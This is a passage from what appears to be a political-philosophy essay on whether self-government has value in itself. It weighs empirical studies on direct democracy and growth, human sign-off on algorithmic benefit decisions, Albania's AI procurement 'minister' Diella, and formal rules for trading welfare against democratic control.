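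The comparison assumes that good policies are equally good for people who cannot vote, but voters have reason to favour policies that suit themselves. Some Swiss towns used to let residents vote on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship, and the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent when elected politicians took over these decisions. If direct democracy gives citizens what they want and makes life harder for foreigners, citizens will gain more from it even if nobody enjoys voting, and subtracting the foreigners' gain from the citizens' will leave a difference that is mistaken for procedural utility.

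Language is another problem, because the cantons with the weakest rights are mostly French-speaking, and French speakers in Switzerland tend to report lower satisfaction for reasons that may have nothing to do with referendums. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), David Dorn and three colleagues used a newer household survey and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they allowed for cultural differences such as language and religion. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter reached a similar conclusion in 2012, but found that people in cantons with more popular votes were more satisfied with how democracy worked.

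Comparing citizens with foreigners does not solve the language problem. A Portuguese builder in Geneva did not grow up with whatever leads Genevans to rate their lives lower. The cultural difference between cantons would therefore be larger among citizens than among foreigners, which is the same pattern that procedural utility would produce.

Benjamin Olken ran a better test in Indonesia, reported in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010). In 49 villages about to receive money for a project such as a road or a well, he randomly assigned the choice of project to either a direct vote or a meeting of village representatives. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and thought they would benefit more. Because he assigned the villages at random, culture cannot explain the difference. Small differences between the projects or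 the novelty of being asked might explain some of it.

Olken's result is the strongest evidence here that people like having a say apart from what they get by it. But it is only weak evidence about *s*, the value that governing oneself adds directly to a life. The villagers rated a project, not their lives, and in the villages without a direct vote, the villagers' own representatives still chose for them. A better satisfaction score would not settle the philosophical question either, since a person can feel pleased with something that adds nothing to her life.

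### Whether democracy costs anything

Democracy may on average make countries richer, in which case people would not usually have to give up prosperity to govern themselves. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per head by about 20 per cent over the following 25 years. The main difficulty was that dictatorships often fall during economic crises, after which a country will usually grow whoever governs it. They therefore compared countries with similar recent economic histories. They also used the regional waves in which democracy tends to spread, because these push some countries towards democracy for reasons other than the state of their own economies.

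Some researchers doubt that this solved the problem. In *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), a response to an earlier version of the work, Julia Ruiz Pozuelo and two colleagues asked 165 experts on individual countries why each country had become democratic. When they looked only at transitions that economic turmoil had not caused, the benefit to growth disappeared. In 2008, Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu had pooled the results of 84 earlier studies and found no direct effect on growth, though democracy seemed to help indirectly, for example through education. Dictators also complicate the comparison by lying about their economies. Luis Martínez compared official figures with the brightness of countries at night in satellite images, and concluded in 2022 that autocracies may exaggerate their yearly growth by about a third. If so, studies that rely on official figures make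 democracy look worse for growth than it is.

Researchers therefore disagree mostly about whether democracy makes countries richer or makes no difference, and few think it makes them much poorer. This means we can't tell how much anyone would sacrifice for democracy from the history of countries choosing it over dictatorship, because an instrumentalist who cared only about income could have made the same choice. Individual countries may differ from the average, and a Singaporean might reasonably doubt that freer elections would have made her country richer.

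The economic cost of independence looks more real for small territories. The economist Geoffrey Bertram found that small islands' incomes tend to follow those of the larger country they are tied to, and that islands still under such a country's sovereignty are generally better off than independent ones. Islands that remain get subsidies, passports and a legal system that investors trust. But some of the gap probably exists because islands already doing well out of the arrangement had the most to lose by leaving, and so stayed. Bermudians, for example, may have voted to stay because they were rich.

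## Human sign-off on automated government decisions

Referendums on independence decide which people will rule. When a government adopts AI, the same people usually stay in charge but decide less themselves, because software drafts rules, ranks applicants or recommends an answer for an official to approve. Keeping an official in the process is popular, but it is harder to say what she must do for the decision to be hers or the country's.

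### Three ways to refuse a claim

Suppose Tom, a roofer with a damaged back and frequent panic attacks, applies for disability benefit. A program analyses his medical records, estimates how likely it is that he cannot work, and recommends refusing him. The state could involve people in this decision in three ways:

1. An official called Joan must sign every recommendation. She signs 400 a day, which gives her just over a minute for each, and she has never changed one.
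2. Nobody looks at Tom's case. The legislature has decided what counts as being unable to work, reviews the results every year, and can change the program's goals or switch it off.
3. An official called Amir sees the recommendation and the reasons for it, knows what the program tends to get wrong, can telephone Tom, and can grant the benefit anyway.

Joan's signature is "constitutive" in Baum and Laux's causal sense, because no refusal takes effect without it. But she intends only to clear her queue. She has formed no intention about Tom, and the refusal doesn't express any view of hers about his back. This is nominal oversight, human approval that exists on paper but does not shape decisions. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) complain in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that it has the form of accountability without the substance. If voters control the program through the legislature,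 the country still governs itself, and it would do so even if Joan's sign-off were removed.

Under the second arrangement, citizens can author the policy. Whether they also author Tom's refusal depends on how much the policy settles. If the rule is that anyone who cannot stand for ten minutes qualifies, the program carries out the legislature's intention about as faithfully as a clerk would. But no statute specifies how many panic attacks a week make roofing impossible, so the program has to supply an answer that no legislator intended, perhaps from patterns in old decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the making of an AI's norms into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength, and combining them into a verdict. For disability benefit, a legislature could easily do the first and might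 manage some of the second, leaving the rest to the program.

The legislature also has to know what the program is doing. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then properly claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the government demanded the benefits back. Engin and colleagues report that officials progressively removed human review of the debt notices, that hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Although Parliament could have stopped the scheme at any time, it had never voted for these debts, because its legislation did not allow the calculation behind them.

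Amir's decisions clearly have human authorship. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes conditions for people to direct AI in research, and these fit his case well. People should set the standards for judging the AI's proposals, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject them, and override them openly. But for the country to govern itself, the legislature must also control the policy. If a department full of thoughtful officials ignored the legislature and followed their own ideas about who deserves help, every decision would have human authorship, but citizens would govern themselves no more than they would under the foreign doctors. Amir can contribute to self-government by deciding the cases that the legislature's policy leaves open.

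### Keeping Joan

Suppose a country already has the second arrangement and is thinking of adding Joan. Her salary and the delay she causes would lower other welfare by one point. With *s* again standing for the direct value of governing oneself, the totals are:

- without Joan: 100 + *s*
- with Joan: 99 + *s*

In the health-budget case, a large enough *s* could justify refusing the system. Here *s* is the same on both lines because Joan does not change who decides anything, so no value of *s* could justify hiring her. Citizens who insist on her signature for its own sake treat it as Smart's sailors treated their almanack. They revere signatures because signatures used to come with judgement. This is fetishism even if self-government has great intrinsic value, and people who believe it does should be especially willing to say so.

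Some reasons for keeping Joan are not fetishistic. She might notice if the program refused everybody one morning, so keeping her would be an inexpensive way to catch that kind of failure. Reformers might also find it easier to give an existing official more time than to create a new post. These are good reasons, but they are about results, and the second is mainly a reason to make her job like Amir's.

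A ceremony can also be harmless. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and hardly anyone minds, because nobody thinks the king writes the laws. Joan's ceremony is worse because Tom may believe somebody considered his claim. If the refusal of Tom's claim causes a scandal, Joan may also take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

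Unfortunately, Amir may turn into Joan. Engin and colleagues call this pressure the accountability-capability paradox: the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it, and the more tempting it is to defer. Suppose the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and Amir, working alone, in 10 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 116 times:

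- Amir is right and the program wrong in 18 cases (2% × 90%).
- The program is right and Amir wrong in 98 cases (98% × 10%).

If Amir overrode the program whenever he disagreed with it, he would make more than five mistakes for every one he corrected. A conscientious official who learned this would stop overriding, except when he had learned something by telephone that the program lacked. Letting him keep deciding the other cases would mean more claims wrongly refused or wrongly paid. Accepting those mistakes need not be fetishism, because his overrides do make the decisions his, but someone has to argue that this is worth the mistakes.

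### Whether the legislature's control is enough

If Amir costs that much, a country might prefer the second arrangement and let the program decide. One objection is that Tom is entitled to have a person decide his claim. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone, and regulators have advised that a token reviewer like Joan does not satisfy it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them supports a general right. He thought a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. In the statistical sense, a program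 is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the people it rates as 70 per cent likely to be unable to work are unable to.

Huq may be correct about Tom, but that would not settle anything about self-government, because the right to a human official that Huq rejects would belong to individuals. Citizens could have reason to go on deciding together even if none of them had that right. Likewise, letting Tom appeal to Amir would give voters no more control over the policy.

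In *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024), Alon Harel and Gadi Perl argue that the decisions of AI algorithms cannot count as public ones, meaning decisions that officials make in the name of citizens. If so, the letter refusing Tom's claim is not really from the state, even though it has the state's crest on it. This seems too strong for simple cases. A driver who stops at a red light is obeying the state, although no official decided to stop her. Their claim is more plausible in Tom's case, because somebody assessing his panic attacks has to exercise judgement that the legislature did not exercise in advance. Harel and Perl also treat the lack of publicness as one consideration in deciding whether to replace officials, so a government could accept their argument and still think that a large enough gain outweighs the loss.

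Engin and colleagues allow no such trade. They describe a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify beforehand. For these, they think, a human must be present in the act of deciding, however good the machine is. They leave open whether humans decide better. Their reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for a decision and lose office over it. They reply to three objections:

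- *People wrote the rules the program follows.* These are decisions that the rules do not settle, so having written the rules does not make someone the author of the decision.
- *A second AI could check the first.* That would lengthen the chain of authority without ending it in a person who answers for the result.
- *Algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge.* Engin and colleagues grant this, but say it improves the decisions without giving anyone responsibility for them.

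The first reply is good, and it explains what is missing when the program weighs Tom's panic attacks. The other two are less convincing. Engin and colleagues themselves say that ministers traditionally answered for every decision made under their authority, which must have included thousands they never saw. A minister could accept responsibility for a program on the same terms. One difference is that a minister could question and discipline a civil servant. Perhaps that is important, but it makes human presence valuable for keeping ministers informed and officials careful, which an instrumentalist would accept.

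Legitimacy is also a standard that people developed for human rulers. John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate because people could not understand how it reached its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity matters only because of its consequences, such as the violation of duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so the usual standards apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks their rule illegitimate needs new grounds. This is a problem for critics of a legislative algorithm that nobody controls, but it helps Tom's government less, because the people who installed the program still owe him an explanation. Joint authorship could supply the new grounds, because on that view citizens lose something when they stop governing together, whatever the algorithm owes them.

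Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, is more willing to accept machine-made policy if the public authorises it. He imagines an AI called Landru whose policies are so good that politicians adopt them all, until a referendum removes the politicians and lets Landru legislate alone. He compares the citizens to an employer with an assistant. If the assistant orders furniture without asking her, he wrongs her, even if she would have ordered the same pieces. If she has told him to decide everything himself, he does not wrong her, but she may still feel that something is missing from her involvement.

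Slater thinks the missing element is autonomy, which people have over a long period rather than at a single moment, so granting power once cannot secure it. Authorisation has to be regular, and a vote once every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would not be enough. It also has to be informed, because people cannot be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. People could not give informed authorisation to a program whose reasoning nobody could explain. Not everyone needs to understand the explanation, as long as some people can understand it and tell the rest.

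The health-budget system would pass the test of information because it publishes its reasons in language that patients can follow. It would probably fail the test of regularity, though Slater does not give a minimum, and ten years is only about twice the term of many parliaments. The voter ignorance that troubled Lovett is a harder problem for Slater, since many human-written laws might also fail the test of information.

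The politicians in Slater's story who approve everything Landru proposes are doing Joan's job for a whole country. Real legislators could come to do the same. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, notes that Albania has used AI to translate its legislation and bring it into line with European Union law. Deputies can be authors of such laws if they know roughly what they are passing and could refuse, but otherwise their vote only adds a signature.

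### Asking a machine what the public wants

A program could also take over the legislature's part and set the goals, by summarising what millions of people say they want. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare this with Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. They ask why a sophisticated version should not replace voting, and one of their answers is that there may be no definite public will to find. Suppose seven people rank three policies:

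| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the policy with the most first-place rankings wins, A wins with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 8 points and B gets 9, so B wins. A machine with perfect data on everyone's preferences would still need a rule for combining them, and somebody would have to choose it.

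Revel and Pénigaud add that voters can see how an election counts them equally, and know that everyone else can see it too. Nobody could check that a language model had given each person's statement the same weight. Asking the model to justify its summary would not help much, because it can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. Better technology might remove these faults, for instance through a published formula that anyone could run. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI that could predict an election with certainty could not replace it, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. An instrumentalist would see little point in holding the election, while someone who believes in joint authorship would object that, without it, citizens would not have made the decision themselves.

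### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system a more prominent place in government than any other country, at least on paper. Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). A program cannot be bribed or intimidated, which has obvious appeal in a country where corrupt procurement is a major obstacle to joining the European Union.

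Diella is not legally an ordinary minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people eligible to sit in parliament. Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree instead gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. Opposition politicians still called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption* (2025) noted that Rama did not at first say what human oversight there would be.

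So the person who answers for Diella is the head of the government whose contracts it is supposed to keep honest. A human minister can be held to account in ways that a program cannot. In February 2026, Euronews Albania reported that special prosecutors wanted parliament to lift the immunity of Belinda Balluku, the already suspended deputy prime minister, so that they could place her under house arrest or in detention. They accused her of violating equality in procurement procedures. The prosecutors had a person to accuse, even though holding her to account was slow and depended on her own party's votes.

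Diella's promised powers have shrunk. Rama originally planned to move procurement decisions from the ministries to Diella step by step, until it awarded every contract. He launched a new procurement model on 17 November 2026. According to the government's account of the launch, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, technology will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions. Rama said work on the new electronic system was only about to start. Diella is to collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the writing of specifications, the setting of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The economy minister had earlier set autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Neither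 account suggests that Diella has awarded a contract.

There is therefore no evidence yet that it has reduced corruption. Rama said at the launch that procedures without competition had fallen from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. The system has not been built, so it cannot have caused these improvements. The figures are also based on the number of bidders, which can be high even when the firms have agreed who should win.

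Prosecutors have begun a major investigation of the agency that built Diella, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) describes the suspected offence as bid-rigging. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The courts may not agree, but the investigation shows why an incorruptible program is not enough, because people who can take bribes still choose what data the program receives, what it optimises and whether anyone follows its advice.

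Albania has so far put Diella's name on procurement decisions that people still make, which is misleading in the opposite way to putting Joan's name on a machine's decisions. One Albanian predicted on social media that the stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame. Rama, by contrast, has announced a second avatar, Gjoni, and Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin* quotes him as hoping that losing bidders will check the records of the process and accept that they deserved to lose. Records good enough for that would be worth publishing whether people or machines make the decisions, but a bidder who finds something wrong in them will still need to know which person to complain about.

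## How much welfare a society may rationally give up

Albania has no hard decision to make about Diella yet, because nobody has shown that it would award contracts better than officials do. The decision becomes hard when another ruler really would govern better. If governing ourselves is part of living well, a country has a reason to turn that ruler down, but it still has to decide how much worse its own government can be before it should accept. Philosophers' views suggest four rules:

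- *Absolute priority.* No gain in other welfare justifies giving up self-government.
- *Priority above a threshold.* The same holds, but only once people have enough to live on.
- *A rate of exchange.* A large enough gain in other welfare outweighs self-government, and a smaller one does not.
- *Incommensurability.* For some gains, handing over power is neither better than keeping it, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

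Three cases help test them. In the first, self-government costs everybody 1 per cent of their income. In the second, the harvest has failed and 300,000 people will starve unless the country puts its food supply under a foreign agency for two years. Sen's finding about democracies and famine suggests this is unlikely, but a war or a crop disease could cause it. In the third, a new ruler would make everybody ten times richer for ever, but nobody could ever take the power back.

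| Rule | 1 per cent loss | Famine | Tenfold gain for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Priority above a threshold | Keep | Hand over | Keep |
| Rate of exchange | Keep, unless self-government is worth very little | Hand over | Hand over, unless it is worth a great deal |
| Incommensurability | Probably keep | Hand over | Perhaps either |

### Absolute priority

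The strictest version of this rule is what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, one value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Nobody seems to treat self-government this way. A country can always improve its self-government a little by closing a hospital ward and spending the money on more polling stations or another referendum. If self-government trumped health, the country should keep doing this until it had no wards left.

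Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, defended a less extreme view. His first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and political liberties such as the vote. It takes priority over his second principle, which governs social and economic inequalities. A society may limit a basic liberty to protect other basic liberties, but not to make people better off. For example, it may not take the vote away from a group that would use it to block economic growth. Rawls thought this held even when the same people lost the liberty and gained from the growth, so a country could not give up its own political liberties for ten times its income.

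The famine is different because Rawls required this priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions". Under these conditions, a society could establish the liberties and let people exercise them fully if it had the political will. Whether it can depends on its culture, its experience of running institutions and its wealth, though it need not be especially rich. In a famine, people who spend all day looking for food can hardly exercise their political liberties fully.

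Rawls's rule may also permit the health-budget system. He distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. A chairman who makes people speak in turn is regulating free speech, while one who forbids them to criticise the government is restricting it. The priority of liberty protects only the "central range of application" of each liberty. Citizens who gave up the health budget for ten years could still vote, stand for office and decide almost everything else, much like citizens of countries where an independent central bank sets interest rates. A follower of Rawls could therefore accept the health-budget system and still oppose abolishing elections.

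His argument also doesn't depend on self-government being valuable in itself. He described a strand of liberal thought in which the political liberties matter mainly because they protect other liberties, and he said they could have priority even if that were true. But then the reason for giving them priority would disappear if people's other liberties were perfectly safe under a machine's rule.

Rawls's clearest argument against fixing how much welfare a liberty is worth concerns religion. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing which religion they belonged to. If they gave minority religions less freedom, they would be gambling that their own was not among them. Rawls thought that people willing to take this gamble did not know what a religious conviction was. He thought the discussion would reach an impasse if somebody replied that every human interest can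 be traded for every other at some rate. But a citizen who gives up her say over ambulances can keep all her beliefs, unlike a believer who betrays her religion by giving it up for money. The argument therefore applies to self-government only for people who care about it as others care about their faith.

### Priority above a threshold

Griffin also described a weaker relation, "discontinuity", in which once people have enough of one good, any amount of a second good outranks any further amount of the first. A country that followed this rule would accept food from anyone during a famine but would not give up self-government for greater comfort. Rawls later moved towards this view in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he allowed that a principle guaranteeing people's basic needs might come before the basic liberties, at least as far as people must have those needs met to understand and use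 the liberties.

Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, uses a threshold of justice instead of welfare. She thinks people have a claim to govern themselves only if they are willing to respect basic justice, which includes protecting essential individual rights. Even then, she thinks the need to prevent conflict or human rights violations can sometimes outweigh a group's strong claim to more self-government.

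Suppose self-government takes priority over any gain in welfare once a country's average income reaches $10,000 a year. A country at $9,900 may give up self-government for a large enough gain, but at $10,000 it must refuse even to become ten times richer. It is hard to see how $100 could make so much difference. A defender of the threshold could say that the priority strengthens gradually as a country gets richer, but that replaces the threshold with a rate of exchange between self-government and welfare that changes with income.

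The rule also has to specify whose welfare must reach the threshold. The country in the health-budget case may be comfortable on average, but the thousand patients who will die without the system are not. If every person must be above the threshold, self-government hardly ever has priority, because some people in every country are dying of something that better decisions could prevent. If only the average counts, the rule ignores people like these patients, who have the strongest complaint.

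### A rate of exchange

A simple model of the third rule makes well-being the logarithm of income plus a constant, *a*, for self-government:

- with self-government: well-being = ln(income) + *a*
- without it: well-being = ln(income)

The logarithm means that each doubling of income improves a life by the same amount, so an extra $1,000 matters less to the rich than to the poor. Like *s*, the constant *a* represents the direct value of governing oneself, but in units that allow a comparison with income.

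Now suppose that keeping self-government costs people a fraction *f* of their income. They are indifferent between keeping it and giving it up when

ln((1 − *f*) × income) + *a* = ln(income)

Income cancels out, leaving *f* = 1 − e^(−*a*), the largest share of income worth giving up for self-government. We can estimate *a* from *c*, the extra income people would demand for giving up self-government, as a share of their current income. By the same reasoning, *a* = ln(1 + *c*).

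The 16.7 per cent premium from the Zurich delegation game gives an *a* of about 0.15 and a largest sacrifice of about 14 per cent of income. Adserà and colleagues' first American price, estimated at 219 per cent of average income, gives an *a* of about 1.16 and a largest sacrifice of about 69 per cent for someone on an average income. The table adds two figures from their later survey of eight countries.

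| Evidence | Compensation demanded | *a* | Largest sacrifice of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich laboratory | 16.7% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Urban China, 2025 | 26% | 0.23 | 21% |
| United States, 2025 | 125% | 0.81 | 56% |
| United States, 2021–22 | 219% | 1.16 | 69% |

These figures illustrate the scale of the trade, but a country cannot use them to decide how much to give up, because the studies measured different things. The Zurich principals put a price on controlling one gamble, while the survey respondents put a price on everything they expected to lose along with free elections. If a country gave up 69 per cent of its income for self-government alone, it would be paying partly for protection against a secret police it might not have had anyway.

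The first survey provides some support for using a logarithm. Adjusted for local prices, the compensation people demanded ranged from $2,141 a month in Brazil to $13,165 in the United States. As a share of average income, the two amounts were much closer, which is roughly what the model would predict if *a* were similar in both countries.

People also usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) pooled studies that measured both amounts for the same goods and found that, on average, people demanded a little over three times what they would pay. The gap was larger for public goods and things people don't buy in markets than for ordinary private goods, and hypothetical questions were not its only cause.

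The model itself produces a gap between what people demand and what they would pay, because a person who has just received a lot of money values each dollar less. At the American figure of 219 per cent, the model has people demanding about three times what they would pay. At the Zurich figure of 14 per cent, it produces hardly any gap, so that figure may be too high. If the Zurich principals would have paid only a third of what they demanded, the largest sacrifice would be nearer 5 per cent.

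Whether a country should use the higher or the lower amount depends partly on who is entitled to the power. If self-government already belongs to the citizens, anyone who wants it should offer what they demand for it. If they have lived for two hundred years under an excellent algorithm, the amount of welfare they would give up to replace it with self-government seems more relevant.

The model gives absurd answers at low incomes. It implies that somebody living on two dollars a day should give up 69 per cent of his income, the same share as a banker, which would kill him. One remedy is to take the logarithm of only the income above what a person needs to survive. With an *a* of 1.16, somebody who has 25 per cent more than he needs to survive would then give up at most about 14 per cent of his income, and somebody with just enough would give up nothing. This keeps the most attractive feature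 of the threshold rule, that the starving should take the food, but removes the sudden jump.

Permanent gains cause a different problem. Suppose rule by experts would permanently raise economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. With an *a* of 1.16, people would be worse off under the experts for about 120 years. By then the country would be 3.19 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and everyone born later would be better off. If future people count as much as present ones and the difference in growth lasts, no finite *a* is large enough to justify refusing expert rule.

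That conclusion depends on extra income always improving lives, and the ratings in the eight-country survey suggest that it may not. If income eventually stops mattering, a finite value for self-government could outweigh any gain in income, and citizens could rationally refuse to become ten times richer. A critic would have a stronger objection if the gain were longer and healthier lives, because their value diminishes more slowly.

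### Incommensurability

Perhaps no exact rate of exchange exists. Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Similarly, someone might think that neither keeping the health budget nor handing it over is better when the system would save a thousand lives, and still think so when it would save a thousand and one. If she had thought the two options exactly equal, the extra life would have made handing the budget over seem better.

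She can still judge extreme cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that although neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, Mozart was obviously more creative than a bad sculptor. A person can likewise be sure that self-government is worth 1 per cent of income and not worth a famine, yet have no best answer for many losses in between. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of such comparisons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests that a person can rationally prefer either option. If so, neither the citizens who refuse the budget system nor those who accept it need be making a mistake.

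Other philosophers deny that values are ever incommensurable. John Broome thinks that in the supposed examples it is merely vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Jake Zuehl, who joins Lovett in defending joint authorship, has argued together with two other philosophers that any two things are comparable, so on his view one of the health budgets must be at least as good as the other. The dispute matters less in practice, because a critic who cannot say where the limit lies will struggle to prove that the citizens have passed it.

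But a country that is free to choose either way can go wrong if it ignores its earlier choices. Suppose it refuses a system that would save a thousand lives a year, then a year later accepts one that would save nine hundred on the same terms. Each decision might be reasonable by itself, but together they leave a hundred more people dead each year than if the country had accepted only the first system, and it gains nothing in return.

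### Who pays

In terms of average welfare, the loss from refusing the system looks surprisingly small. Suppose the country has fifty million people with an average income of $72,000. The thousand extra deaths then add 1 in 50,000 to the average person's annual risk of dying. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, a figure economists derive from how people trade money against small risks. At that rate, the extra risk is as bad as losing $260 a year, or about 0.4 per cent of income. Control of the health budget would justify this loss if it contributed an *a* of only 0.004, about a fortieth of the value that the Zurich figure implies for self-government as a whole.

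Governments use this kind of calculation to decide how much to spend on safer roads. But it treats a thousand deaths as though fifty million people had each lost $260, when a thousand people lose their lives and everybody else loses nothing. Many of the thousand will also get little or no authorship in return, because they are children, foreign residents who cannot vote, or people who have never taken any interest in politics.

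Even when everyone loses the same share of income, a majority can gain by keeping self-government while the country as a whole loses. Suppose a country has a hundred people with equal incomes. Forty-five are adults for whom self-government has an *a* of 0.3. It is worth nothing to the other thirty adults or to the twenty-five children, at least for now. The forty-five would accept any loss of up to 26 per cent of income, and they can outvote the thirty. But the average *a* is only 0.135, which justifies a loss of less than 13 per cent. If the loss is 20 per cent, the forty-five vote to keep self-government and are better off for it, but the total well-being of the hundred people is lower.

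The losers can complain that others benefit by giving up money, and sometimes lives, that don't belong to them. They might also appeal to Brennan's right to competent government, though a conscientious legislature may satisfy that right. Defenders can point out that majorities impose losses like these all the time, as when a higher speed limit saves drivers time and kills some people who never drive. But a legislature that raises the limit should be able to argue that faster travel is worth the risk to people in general, including those it might kill. By that standard, a majority may not justify the losses by its own enjoyment of authorship alone.

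Stilz would answer that people may make some decisions for themselves even when these affect others. Pensioners have an interest in how much her child will earn, since his taxes will help to pay for their pensions, but they have no right to vote on whether he learns the piano or computer programming. She thinks the proper way to protect outsiders is to limit what families and peoples may decide. Parents may choose piano lessons but may not leave a child uneducated. So a country may keep a somewhat worse health budget if it still gives patients the care that justice requires. This principle is reasonable, but the thousand patients could still ask why justice requires no more care than the legislature happens to provide.

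Children have interests on both sides. An eight-year-old will be eighteen when the ten-year grant ends. If the country refuses the system, she runs a greater risk of dying so that adults can govern during years when she could not have voted anyway. If the grant were permanent, however, she would never have a say over the health budget. Defenders of self-government therefore have a stronger case to make to her against a permanent transfer of power than against a temporary one.

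People abroad have the strongest complaint, because a country's decisions can harm them although they have no part in its self-government. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. In a joint election, thirty million Peruvians who wanted to protect their factories would outvote ten million Bolivians. An unelected international commission might be fairer if it considered everyone's interests and let people challenge its decisions. The same problem arises with climate change, since the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how much to cut its own emissions. In 2024, Stilz cited estimates that countries' pledges for 2030 would lead to 2.5°C of warming by 2100, and their actual policies to 2.7°C, although the agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Her support for a stronger international authority shows that someone can value self-government highly and still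 deny that it includes a right to harm other countries.

Within a country, those who want self-government could offer to pay for it themselves. In the example of the hundred people, if the loss were less than about 12 per cent of income, the forty-five who want self-government could fully compensate the other fifty-five and still be better off than without it. They could not afford to do so if the loss were 20 per cent. This would reverse the arrangement in Ober's *Demopolis*, where people who decline citizenship may have to pay higher taxes.

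In the health-budget case, the citizens who reject the machine could vote to raise their own taxes and spend enough on hospitals for the legislature's budget to save as many patients as the machine's would have. They would then be giving up their own money for self-government rather than other people's lives. A critic could object that the machine would save even more patients with the larger budget. But almost any country could save more patients by spending more, and few people think it must keep doing so whatever the cost. If the citizens refuse to pay the extra tax, they probably value self-government less than they say.

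### Choosing ends and delegating means

A country can often get most of what a better decision-maker offers while keeping most of its self-government. Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims and let politicians and experts work out how to achieve them. The legislature could decide how much a child's life counts compared with an old person's and how long people should have to wait for an ambulance, and the machine could then work out how many ambulances each town needs. If better logistics accounts for nine hundred of the thousand lives the machine would save each year, a country that keeps control of its aims gives up a hundred lives a year instead of a thousand.

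In the model, a country might be right to refuse the whole offer but wrong to refuse part of it. Suppose that *a* is 0.15 and that handing over everything would raise incomes by 10 per cent, which adds 0.095 to well-being. The country should refuse, because it would lose more than it gained. Now suppose that delegating only the means would raise incomes by 8 per cent, adding 0.077, and would sacrifice a fifth of the value of self-government, or 0.03. The country should accept this offer. Citizens who reject it because they rejected the larger one are making a mistake by their own standards.

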